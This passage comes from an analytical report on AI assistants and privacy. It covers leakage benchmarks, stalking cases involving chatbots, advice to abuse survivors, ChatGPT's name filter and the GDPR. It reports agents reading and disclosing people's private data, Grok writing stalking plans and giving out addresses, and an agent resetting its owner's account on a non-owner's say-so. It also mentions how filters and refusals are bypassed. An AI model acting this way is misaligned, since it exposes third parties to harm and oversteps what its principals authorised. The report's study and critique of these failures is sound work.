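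Leakage also depends on the recipient and on the software running the model. *CI-Work* found that agents leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and on 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, so testing the model alone would not be enough.

Even a low leak rate can add up over a long job. If a share q of steps is free of leaks and each step is independent, the chance that a job with n steps has no leak is

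qⁿ

In Staab and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an 89.5% chance of handling each step without a leak. Over six steps, that gives 0.895⁶, or about 51%, close to the 52.9% of jobs it completed without a leak. An assistant that handles each step safely nine times out of ten will therefore expose something in about half of six-step jobs.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks in a single run, and on 46.0% of tasks at least once in five runs. If each run were independent and every task equally risky, the five-run figure would be about 86% (1 − 0.675⁵ ≈ 0.86). Some tasks must therefore be much more likely than others to produce a leak, and an assistant that has handled one kind of request safely several times may still fail on another.

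Users may not notice these leaks, because the agent usually does what they wanted. In Staab and colleagues' test, between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks occurred on steps the agent completed successfully. In an earlier pilot, an agent passing volunteer details to a food bank coordinator included a volunteer's history of addiction recovery, and the user would have seen only that the message had been sent.

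### Reading more than the task requires

An agent can put private information at risk before it sends anything. PrivacyPeek, the test by Zhang and colleagues, measures what agents read. In each of its 1,182 invented cases, the agent can finish the task using a defined minimum of information. In one case, a scholarship committee needs a report that contains a student's grades and research record. A spreadsheet with the same name also describes the student's psychiatric treatment, and the agent does not need to open it.

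All ten models read personal information they didn't need, at rates ranging from 6.8% of cases for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks generally read more of this information (rank correlation 0.82). More capable agents may search more thoroughly for useful material, which is a disadvantage if they read about someone's health.

Zhang and colleagues then disabled each agent's tools, so that it couldn't look anything up, and asked it a follow-up question about a protected fact. When an agent had read unnecessary information, it disclosed a protected fact 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Some agents also disclosed protected facts when the researchers had detected no excess reading, so limiting what an agent reads would not prevent every disclosure.

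Labelling files as confidential did not reliably reduce disclosure. Five models disclosed more when the label was present, and three disclosed clearly less. However, the labelled and unlabelled cases were different, so the label may not have caused the increase.

### Forms that ask for too much

When a website asks for information the user hasn't provided, a person might leave the field blank, but an agent may search the user's other records to fill it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forms for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical visit. Each form required a detail missing from the user's summary but available in records the agent could reach. The forms also presented optional information as helpful, but contained no hidden instructions.

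In the tasks they completed, agents disclosed an average of 38.6% of the details that the researchers tracked about other people, including job referees, travel companions and relatives. The study's headline figure of about 37% combines this result with a score for excess information about the user, so it is not the percentage of tasks in which agents leaked information.

Some of these disclosures might be acceptable. The study counts anything in an optional field as unauthorised, and most agents filled in all the family contact fields on the medical form even when its wording didn't encourage them to. Many patients would willingly give a relative's number as an emergency contact. It is harder to justify giving a shop other household members' details so that a customer can return a purchase.

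Cheong and colleagues attribute disclosure mainly to the missing detail, but this explanation did not fit every form. On the travel form, several models disclosed more when the summary included everything they needed, perhaps because they focused more on the optional fields. On the job application, three models made up the missing email address instead of looking for it, which protected the real address but caused the application to fail.

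### What the remedies cost

The studies tested several ways to reduce these leaks. They used different tests and measures, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Effect on disclosure | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only permitted sources (Cheong and colleagues) | Tasks completed without disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3% | Tasks completed fell to 29.8%, from either 41.1% or 52.8% |
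| Check of optional form fields before submission (Cheong and colleagues) | Share of other people's details disclosed fell from 43.9% to 1.4% | Tasks completed stayed at 65.0% |
| Instruction to consider the recipient first (Goel and Gurevych) | Leaks in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2% | Scenarios with all required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3% |
| Separate filter without knowledge of the task (Goel and Gurevych) | Scenarios with a leak fell from 37.7% to 10.2% | Scenarios with all required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5% |
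| Review of the agent's plan, Gemini 3.8 Flash (Staab and colleagues) | Steps with a leak fell from 10.5% to 5.0% | Average usefulness fell from 0.97 to 0.94 |
| Review of the agent's plan, DeepSeek V3.2 (Staab and colleagues) | Steps with a leak fell from 30.5% to 6.0% | Average usefulness fell from 0.90 to 0.72 |

Cheong and colleagues give two different baseline task completion rates for their first remedy, so the remedy lowered completion by somewhere between 11 and 23 percentage points. Some agents withheld information so strictly that they put placeholders in required fields. Others still opened the forbidden records but left the contents out of the form.

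An instruction is easy to add, but its effect depends heavily on its content. Goel and Gurevych got their best results by making the agent identify the recipient and what that person should receive before writing anything. This looks promising, though they tried it on only three models. Staab and colleagues tried a general instruction to protect privacy, which changed the share of leak-free steps by at most 3.2 percentage points and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues' privacy instruction reduced unnecessary reading, but more than half of it remained for every model they tested.

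Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting access through software tools that return only the fields a task needs, such as two laboratory results instead of a patient's whole record. They did not test this, so it is unknown how much it would reduce the agent's usefulness. The reduction would probably be small in their own cases, because the minimum information each one requires is known. In ordinary work, somebody has to decide in advance what the agent will need, and a website can always require something else.

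In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent used by several people sees each user's private background only after that user shares it. *Harness-MU* (2026) adds software that searches every outgoing reply for protected text and sends a refusal instead if the recipient is not authorised to see it. Like other filters that match text, this software would probably miss a paraphrase.

A more ambitious approach is information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, finds that this is the only kind of safeguard that covers both secrets an agent pieces together from several sources and secrets it infers across sessions. It also finds that no existing test follows an agent through all its data sources under a single privacy policy, so it is hard to know how well any safeguard would work for a complete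 assistant.

Checking a message before it is sent works best when there is something reliable to compare it with. Cheong and colleagues used a second model to compare each form field with the user's summary and clear any optional field that the summary did not support. Goel and Gurevych's filter had no information about the task when it identified sensitive content, so it often removed information that the recipient needed.

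The first check left the completion rate unchanged partly because it never alters required fields. For the same reason, it let through the unauthorised information that GPT-5.4 put into those fields. The method might also work less well for emails, which have no clear division between required and optional fields.

PrivacyFlow, a system by Staab and colleagues, does more of its work before the agent acts. It has a model list the information a plan would send, work out what each recipient could infer from it, and then approve, revise or block the plan, or consult the user. Across six models, this reduced the number of steps with a leak by 53% to 80%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it also made each job take about 3.9 times as long and use 2.9 times as many tokens.

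Much of the lost usefulness did not prevent any leaks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow caused 240 new task failures, but 201 of them were on steps where neither version of the agent had leaked anything. Most often, the plan left out details the agent needed to finish the task. Better planning might therefore recover some of the usefulness without causing more leaks.

### Asking a person first

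PrivacyFlow can also ask the user to approve a disclosure. GPT-5.4 asked on 89% of steps, so often that the assistant would be of little use. The share of its jobs that met the researchers' standards for both privacy and usefulness rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 25% of steps, and its share rose from 67.8% to 79.9%. However, the researchers counted every approved disclosure as acceptable, and the "user" was another model that agreed to most requests.

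Real users might object more often, or they might approve requests without reading them. They also can't consent for a friend mentioned in a message. Cheong and colleagues argue that approval can come too late, because by the time a user sees a completed form, the agent has already searched the private records and the form looks ready to submit. They think asking before the agent opens those records would be more useful.

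The agent also has to ask the right person for confirmation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie wanted Ash to delete an email in which she had told it a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole account and asked her twice to confirm. She agreed both times, but the account belonged to Ash's owner. The reset cut Ash off from its email and left the secret on the email provider's server.

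## Stalking and harassment with a chatbot's help

Tests of chatbots usually stop once the chatbot has revealed the information. The harm to the person exposed depends on who gets her details and what he does with them, and the best evidence of this comes from criminal cases. In these cases, chatbots mostly provided encouragement and advice. There seems to be no well-documented case in which a stalker learned from a chatbot where to find his victim.

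### The Dadig case

In 2025 Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, stalked and threatened 11 women from at least five US states. According to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026), he turned up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, followed them from work, and published their pictures, names and locations. He also talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. Two of the women obtained protection orders, which he violated online and in person.

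A federal grand jury indicted Dadig on 14 counts in December 2025, and he pleaded guilty to 11 in March 2026. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison, calling his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable". The sentencing guideline range was 41 to 51 months, according to the local news outlet TribLive.

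Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* quotes the indictment's account of what Dadig said ChatGPT told him. By that account, ChatGPT mostly encouraged him, for example by saying that he should continue his podcast because "haters" would bring in money, and that God planned for him to build a platform. It also allegedly told him to keep messaging women and to visit places where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. The quoted passages contain no victim's address, phone number or other private detail. Dadig had met most of the women at gyms, where several of them worked, so he already knew where to find them.

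The advice about gyms may not have made much difference either. Court Watch reports that Pittsburgh gyms first banned him in the summer of 2024, about a year before the period his guilty plea covers.

The effect of the encouragement is harder to judge. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged Dadig is his own, as Ward points out in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. His plea doesn't confirm it, because the crimes he admitted don't depend on what a chatbot told him. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) cites a Rolling Stone article with screenshots in which ChatGPT affirmed a stalker's delusions about his victims. The paper doesn't name the man, but the details match Dadig's case.

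Even if ChatGPT did encourage him, he might have stalked the women anyway. His lawyer told the court that he had bipolar disorder, was severely ill at the time and had gone into hospital three times that autumn. The legal website FindLaw notes that prosecutors have not accused OpenAI of wrongdoing. A company can still share moral responsibility if it hasn't broken the law.

### What the Durham and Swansea report found

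*Invisible No More*, by McGlynn and colleagues at Durham and Swansea universities, is a broader study of chatbots and violence against women and girls. Over five months, they reviewed existing research, interviewed 15 people from women's organisations, technology companies, law and regulation, and held a workshop. Their search returned 2,345 studies, but only 16 were relevant. Twelve of those were academic. Five of the twelve had passed peer review, and six were about a single companion chatbot, Replika. The researchers did not interview survivors because they lacked the time and money to do so safely.

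McGlynn and colleagues sort abuse into four categories by the chatbot's role. A chatbot can *drive* abuse, for example by sending its user unwanted sexual messages. It can also *enable* a user to abuse someone else, *simulate* abuse in role play, or *normalise* abuse by excusing it. A chatbot that advises a stalker enables abuse. McGlynn and colleagues consider this markedly more dangerous than older misuse of technology, because a chatbot can tailor its advice to a particular victim while encouraging the user.

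When investigators testing Grok asked how someone might stalk a former partner, it set out a plan in stages that ended in physical violence. It also wrote a plan for stalking a university classmate. After the investigators named the university and said the classmate was an athlete, Grok added details from game schedules and social media profiles. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, separately tested several chatbots and received advice on stalking and on harassing people anonymously.

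These tests show what some chatbots will tell a user who asks, but not that any real stalker has followed such a plan. McGlynn and colleagues don't report how many requests the testers made or how many the chatbots refused, so the failure rate is unknown. They also argue that chatbots move people more quickly from curiosity to abuse. This is plausible, but they don't compare people who used a chatbot with people who didn't.

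### From a chatbot's answer to a victim's door

McGlynn and colleagues describe an American case in which a woman's former friend built chatbots that posed as her, using platforms where users can design their own. The friend gave one of them the woman's employment history, her hobbies, and her husband's name and workplace, so that it would reveal these facts in conversation. The chatbots invited men to the woman's home for sex, and strangers pulled into her driveway and parked outside. A court convicted the friend of stalking and harassment.

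The case shows that a chatbot's replies can put someone in physical danger, but it didn't involve coaxing. The offender already had the woman's details, and the men who received them didn't have to get past a refusal.

Other cases mostly involve encouragement or threats. Futurism, quoted by McGlynn and colleagues, found at least ten cases in which a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, fed a user's fixation on a real person. Some users came to believe that they had a special bond with that person or that the person had seriously wronged them, and some went on to commit harassment, stalking or domestic abuse.

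Darren Zhou pleaded guilty in a Florida stalking case (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, received eight years of probation after OpenAI reported ChatGPT conversations about threats against his former girlfriend (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*). The case is evidence that a developer can detect a dangerous user, but not that ChatGPT helped Zhou find her.

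The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that such disclosures are rare. A woman who finds a stalker outside her house may never learn how he got the address, and prosecutors can usually prove stalking without knowing. Developers could check their own records, but not all of them do. An interviewee from the technology industry told McGlynn and colleagues that his company treats what users type as private and scans it only for child sexual abuse material. Grok gave reporters the current addresses of ten private individuals from their names alone, so at least one stalker has probably used a chatbot this way.

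### Kinds of harm

The most serious harm is physical. According to the indictment, Dadig approached a woman in an Iowa parking garage, followed her to her car and put his hands around her neck. Other evidence suggests that online abuse and physical danger often occur together. McGlynn and colleagues cite a UN report in which more than 40% of women in public life described offline harm linked to violence that began online. They also report that every case reaching the helpline of the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a British stalking charity, now has both online and offline elements. Neither finding separates the effect of chatbots from that of other technology.

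People can harass someone from a distance. When one woman stopped talking to Dadig, he sent her nude pictures and called her workplace from several different numbers. A phone number or the name of an employer is enough for this kind of abuse. A victim can change her number with some trouble, but changing her job or home is much harder.

There is less evidence of fraud. Personal facts could help a criminal impersonate someone or answer a security question, but no fraud prosecution appears to involve facts disclosed by a chatbot. One recent fraud involved AI but required no private information. Phillips (2026), in *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*, reports that a man used AI cloning software to imitate a public figure and took more than a quarter of a million dollars from the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, through a fake endorsement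 deal.

Exposure can also force people to change how they live to protect themselves. One of Dadig's victims moved home, lost sleep and worked fewer hours because she was afraid that he would appear at her workplace. She lived with these effects even on days when he stayed away. Similarly, someone who learns that a hostile stranger has her address must decide whether to move before she knows whether he will ever come. A count of assaults or threatening messages would not include this harm.

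Women who have never been stalked may also take precautions. Rebecca Hitchen of the End Violence Against Women Coalition told McGlynn and colleagues that dealing with AI had become an "extension of women's safety work". McGlynn and colleagues think this wariness helps explain why women use services such as ChatGPT less than men do, and they warn that it could put women at a disadvantage at work. Fear of abuse is a plausible reason for the gap, but the researchers don't measure how much it contributes, and there could be other reasons.

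### Survivors who ask the same questions

Refusing every question about stalking would protect some people and harm others. A woman who suspects that her former husband has put spyware on her phone needs to know how spyware works, but a man who wants to spy on his former wife needs the same information. Emma Pickering of Refuge notes that when a chatbot advises someone who fears a stalker, it also describes what the stalker might do, so its advice can also serve as tips for stalkers.

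In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots answer survivors of such abuse, in which someone uses phones, shared accounts, trackers and similar tools to monitor, harass or control a partner. The researchers gathered 1,183 questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora, kept 385 that met their criteria, and chose 193 that covered 17 types of abuse. They classed 139 of these as questions a survivor might ask. The other 54 seemed to come from people who wanted to commit abuse, such as one who asked which spyware worked on a particular phone.

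The researchers put survivors' questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Experts then rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using advice from organisations that support survivors. They rated GPT-4o on all 139 questions and each of the other chatbots on 43.

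None of the four chatbots refused a survivor's question, but the experts found something wrong with 86% of the answers (the paper's introduction gives 81%). They judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's unsafe, with the other two in between. Aimee's rate comes from only 43 answers, so the true figure could be from about 60% to 85%. Even so, the specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general ones.

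The recurring safety problems were all missing warnings. Most often, in 88 instances, the chatbot didn't tell the survivor to collect evidence without alerting the abuser. In another 80, it didn't mention that changing passwords or devices might make the abuser escalate. Some advice was wrong. The chatbots recommended a VPN 21 times as protection against spyware, hijacked accounts or harassment, but a VPN mainly hides a user's internet address and stops none of these. Five times they suggested ways to jam or fake a GPS signal, and jamming is illegal in the United States.

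These ratings depend on judgement. When two researchers rated the same 30 answers, they largely agreed about completeness and safety. They also agreed that all 30 were fully accurate, so the exercise can't show whether they would agree about which answers were inaccurate.

Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 survivors, who gave 570 ratings of how confident they would feel following an answer and how difficult the answer would be to follow. The survivors felt most confident about Aimee's answers, which the experts had most often found unsafe. Across all four chatbots, survivors rated the answers that experts considered perfect no differently from the rest. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the survey could have missed a real difference, but the results suggest that survivors can't rely on their own sense of whether an answer is safe.

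Many of them recognised the danger of escalation, which came up 72 times in their comments. When asked about leaving a phone plan that an abuser controlled, one person whose spouse paid the bills wrote that "it could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it".

### What blanket refusal would cost

Refusing these questions may not be safer than answering them, even though so many of the answers were unsafe. Prakash and colleagues did not compare the answers with what survivors would do after a refusal. The researchers know of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology abuse, and earlier research found that search engines and online forums often give incomplete, inaccurate or unsafe advice. A chatbot that gives good advice but omits a warning may still be better than a search engine or forum, depending on how much the warning matters.

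Missing warnings also seem easier to fix than a general lack of knowledge. Prakash and colleagues suggest giving chatbots a vetted collection of advice to consult, or training them on answers that experts have corrected, though they tested neither. Newer models may do better than the two general models in the study, which came out in 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also didn't use extended reasoning, and each chatbot answered only once, with no chance to ask about the survivor's situation.

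Refusing all 193 questions would have turned away 139 apparent survivors to stop 54 possible abusers. The researchers chose the questions to cover many kinds of abuse, so the proportion of survivors among real users could be quite different. But refusing everyone would still turn away many survivors unless nearly everyone who asked was an abuser.

Selective refusal would be better if chatbots could recognise abusers, but these four often didn't. All of them answered some of the abusers' questions. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds, though that share may be imprecise because the experts' sample for each included only six such questions. The test also made abusers harder for GPT-4o and Claude to recognise, because the researchers' standard prompt introduced every user as a victim, so the results don't show how these two models would treat an abuser who made no such claim. They do show that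 a false claim makes abusers hard to recognise, because a real survivor would introduce herself in the same way.

Refusing and referring the user to a charity also causes problems. Pickering told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots now send more people to Refuge without checking whether it is the right service for them. Its helpline has received considerably more reports, many of them unsuitable, and its staff have to sort through them.

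A narrower rule would withhold only answers that expose someone. A chatbot could refuse to give a named person's address and still explain how to check a car for a tracker or how a survivor can remove her own details from search results, since neither explanation reveals anything about another person. The chatbots left out the advice about search results, or gave it incompletely, 27 times.

That rule would still fail some survivors. A woman might have good reason to ask whether her abuser has moved to her town. The police or a support service could help her better because, unlike a chatbot, they can check who is asking.

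## Blocked names and the right to erasure

Someone who learns that a chatbot is giving out her details, or making up stories about her, will probably want the developer to stop it. In late 2024 users found one way OpenAI had been trying to do this when they noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. Any answer that reached the name turned into an error message and the chat ended, as Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024).

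Many users then tried to make ChatGPT say the name. One even changed their own name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. Others looked for more names with the same effect and found at least six, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Two of these men had publicly accused ChatGPT of spreading falsehoods about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that ChatGPT was already failing on his name about a month after the threat, a year and a half before most people noticed. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* quotes Turley, an American law professor, as saying that ChatGPT invented a claim that he had sexually harassed someone on a trip that never took place, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

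The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Zittrain is a law professor who has spoken about people's right to have information about them removed, and Scorza was on the board of Italy's data protection authority. An investor claimed that several of the people had filed removal requests under European law, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Nobody established which David Mayer the block referred to, if any. One man whom internet users suspected told the Guardian he had never had any contact with ChatGPT.

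OpenAI told the same newspaper that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to ZME Science. OpenAI soon removed the block on David Mayer, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several of the other names still caused errors. In another statement, quoted by Mind Matters, the company said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why it had used such tools for these men.

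### What a name filter does

OpenAI has not published the details, but the errors are what a simple output filter would produce. As the chatbot writes its answer, such a filter checks the text so far against a list of forbidden names. If it finds one, it stops the answer and shows an error, whatever pretext the user gave.

Blocking a name works fairly well against defamation, because a false accusation does little damage if the chatbot cannot attach it to a name. It protects contact details less well. If someone asks for a mayor's mobile number, the answer might contain only the digits, and a filter that looks for the mayor's name would let them through.

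The filter also leaves any memorised text in the model's parameters, so another product that runs the same model without the filter could reveal it. The team that obtained New York Times employees' email addresses had used a similar gap in OpenAI's interface for outside programmers.

A filter that looks only for a name can't tell people with the same name apart. If 500 people share a name and users ask about each equally often, a block requested by one of them will stop 499 answers about the others for every one about him. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also suggests that a website owner could put a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from processing that page.

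Blocking a name can draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. An ordinary refusal looks much the same no matter who the user asks about, but an error that occurs with only a handful of names suggests that the people with those names have something to hide. Many people probably first heard of the false claims about Hood and Turley from reports of the errors.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by blocking the private detail instead of the name. A mobile number usually belongs to one person, so a filter for those digits in any format would rarely affect anyone else. But the developer would have to keep a record of the number, which is awkward if its owner has asked for erasure. It could keep only a hash, a scrambled version that can't be directly reversed, and compare it with the hash of each number in an answer. But a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possible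 ten-digit numbers to find the match, so the developer would also need to mix a secret key into the calculation.

This approach wouldn't have helped Hood or Turley, because a model can phrase a false story in endless ways. That may be why OpenAI blocked the names.

### The rights to erasure and accuracy

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data on certain grounds. For example, they can ask if the company processed the data unlawfully, if it no longer needs the data, or if they object to the processing and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so a politician cannot use it to erase a true report of a scandal just because it is embarrassing.

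The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Under Article 5(1)(d), a company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and Article 16 gives the person a right to have it corrected.

Article 17 is often called the right to be forgotten, an idea made famous by a 2014 case against Google. The EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the pages stay online. A name filter also leaves the underlying information in place, but it is much cruder. Google can remove a link to one page about a man and still show others about him and his namesakes, whereas ChatGPT's filter blocked every answer that contained the name.

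The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has tested these rights in complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all other information about the person. If so, OpenAI blocked names partly because it is hard to change one fact in a model.

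A year later, noyb took up a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. None of this had happened, but the answer also contained some details that resembled his real life. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that it had the age gap between his sons roughly right. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

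The complaint from noyb (2025) relies on the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d). According to Fast Feed's *ChatGPT accused of saying an innocent man murdered his children*, noyb asks for a fine, removal of the false information and changes to the model. OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

ChatGPT stopped giving the false answer after it began searching the web for people, and noyb thinks the searches are the reason. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports that Holmen and noyb still worry that the model has retained the story. Web search gives a chatbot a better source than its own guesses, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

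OpenAI could argue that an invented crime is not data about anyone. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that whether it is depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. On that view Holmen has a strong case, because he asked a factual question and got an answer with his full name in it. He filed the complaint in Norway, but by October 2026 it was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

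### Italy's fine

In December 2024, Italy's privacy authority, on whose board Scorza sat, announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to tell them enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about how the company trains its models.

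A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, including the order for the campaign. The court released its full reasoning in May 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the judge held that Italy had no power to decide the case and did not clear OpenAI of the violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published immediately after the annulment, had wrongly treated it as a defeat for the substance of the authority's case.

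Which country can act also matters for Holmen. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases, and most large American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Italian fine was the only one a European authority had imposed over the launch of a generative AI product. Neither of the violations that ABC News reports concerned a chatbot disclosing one person's details to another, so even if the fine had survived, a person exposed this way would have learned little from it about her own rights.

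### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR covers personal data, so a woman can demand that her phone number be erased from a model, and not just from its answers, only if the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered whether models do at Ireland's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and tells authorities to decide case by case.

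The Board's test has two parts. For each person i whose data went into the training, let eᵢ be the likelihood that someone could extract her data directly from the model, and qᵢ the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The model counts as anonymous only if

eᵢ and qᵢ are both insignificant for every i

The Board gives no number for "insignificant", but it requires authorities to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A model open to the public therefore needs to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can use.

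A developer can't show that a model is anonymous by pointing to a low average rate of leakage, because the test applies to every person. In the Enron experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues, the models leaked only 2.1% of all the email addresses but more than a quarter of the most repeated ones.

It is also hard to pass the test by experiment. Suppose that a developer picks 1,000 people at random from its training data, tries to obtain their details and fails every time. The share of people whose details it could obtain might still be as high as p, where

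(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

at 95% confidence. This gives p ≈ 0.3%. If the training data covered 100 million people, up to 300,000 of them could still be exposed. The Board adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

If a chatbot gives out a woman's phone number after a polite follow-up, that is direct evidence that the model can reveal personal data, and its earlier refusal does not make it anonymous. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* describes the prompt as the key to identifying someone and argues that each application must be assessed for whether people are reasonably likely to use that key.

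The number shows that the model's parameters contain personal data only if the model produced it from memory. When a chatbot such as Grok copies an address from a data broker's page, it is processing personal data in its answer, but this doesn't show that its parameters contain the address.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The Court of Justice has held that a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. A jailbreak that only a skilled team can devise may therefore not count. But once somebody publishes it, anyone can copy it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the flaw.

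According to the Board, output filters can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. This is a particular problem for open models, which people can run without the developer's filter. Blocking a name in ChatGPT could help OpenAI comply with the law, but wouldn't make the model anonymous.

A model that fails the test can still be legal. The developer needs a legal basis for using it, often a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people in the data, and has to respect those people's rights. The Board suggests letting people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the answer, so that the developer can try unlearning techniques. These techniques often suppress information without removing it. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to delete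 the data or, where proportionate, the whole model.

### Hamburg's contrary view

Five months before the Board's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had reached a very different conclusion. The Commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. On this view, people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model.

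The argument starts from how models break text into tokens. A model might split the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It stores numbers that make "ller" a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts, not the name itself. The Court of Justice has treated items such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but these exist to identify a particular car and, through it, its owner. The Commissioner argues that tokens and the relationships between them have no such function and reflect patterns in language.

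This is persuasive for a common surname, which a model would learn from thousands of unrelated people, but less so for a phone number. No pattern in German makes a particular sequence of digits follow Mia Müller's name. If a model reliably produces her number when asked, its parameters link the digits to her, even if nobody can locate the link. The Board's opinion similarly holds that information can relate to a person even when its technical encoding hides the connection.

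Second, the Commissioner accepts that researchers have extracted training data but doubts that their methods count in law. Such attacks take expertise and time, and checking the results requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. Nasr and colleagues reported that their attack on ChatGPT cost $200, but the Commissioner objects that this figure covers only the queries, not the researchers' work or the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.

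The objection fairly describes what the study required, but a stranger who obtains a woman's phone number can check it by calling her, without nine terabytes of text. The Enron experiments also showed that extraction doesn't always take a sophisticated attack. The Commissioner's strongest point is that a correct answer may only be a guess.

In everyday cases the two views have similar results, since the Hamburg Commissioner still expects companies to use filters against extraction and to correct or erase false output. The views differ when the model's training was unlawful. The Commissioner holds that unlawful training doesn't affect a company that later uses the model, while the Board expects that company to have made an appropriate check of whether the training was lawful. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that such checks would take considerable effort.

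In 2023, Denmark's authority had already taken a position like Hamburg's. In 2025, Germany's federal commissioner opened a consultation on personal data in AI models, so the Board's opinion had not ended the debate there.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of changes to EU digital law known as the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. Developers might then have argued that a determined user's ability to extract a memorised phone number doesn't by itself make the number personal data in the developers' hands.

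EU governments rejected that change. Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The governments did support another change that favours developers, which would generally recognise a legitimate interest in processing personal data to develop and operate AI. In *AI*, noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argues that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. noyb campaigns against such changes and uses strong language, but the change would probably make it harder to demand erasure on the ground that a developer had no legal basis for its training. People could still object to the use of their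 data, which could lead to erasure.

The changes to the GDPR are not yet law. They still have to be negotiated with the European Parliament, which had not settled its own position when the governments agreed theirs. A separate part of the package, on the EU's AI Act, received final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

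### California and public information

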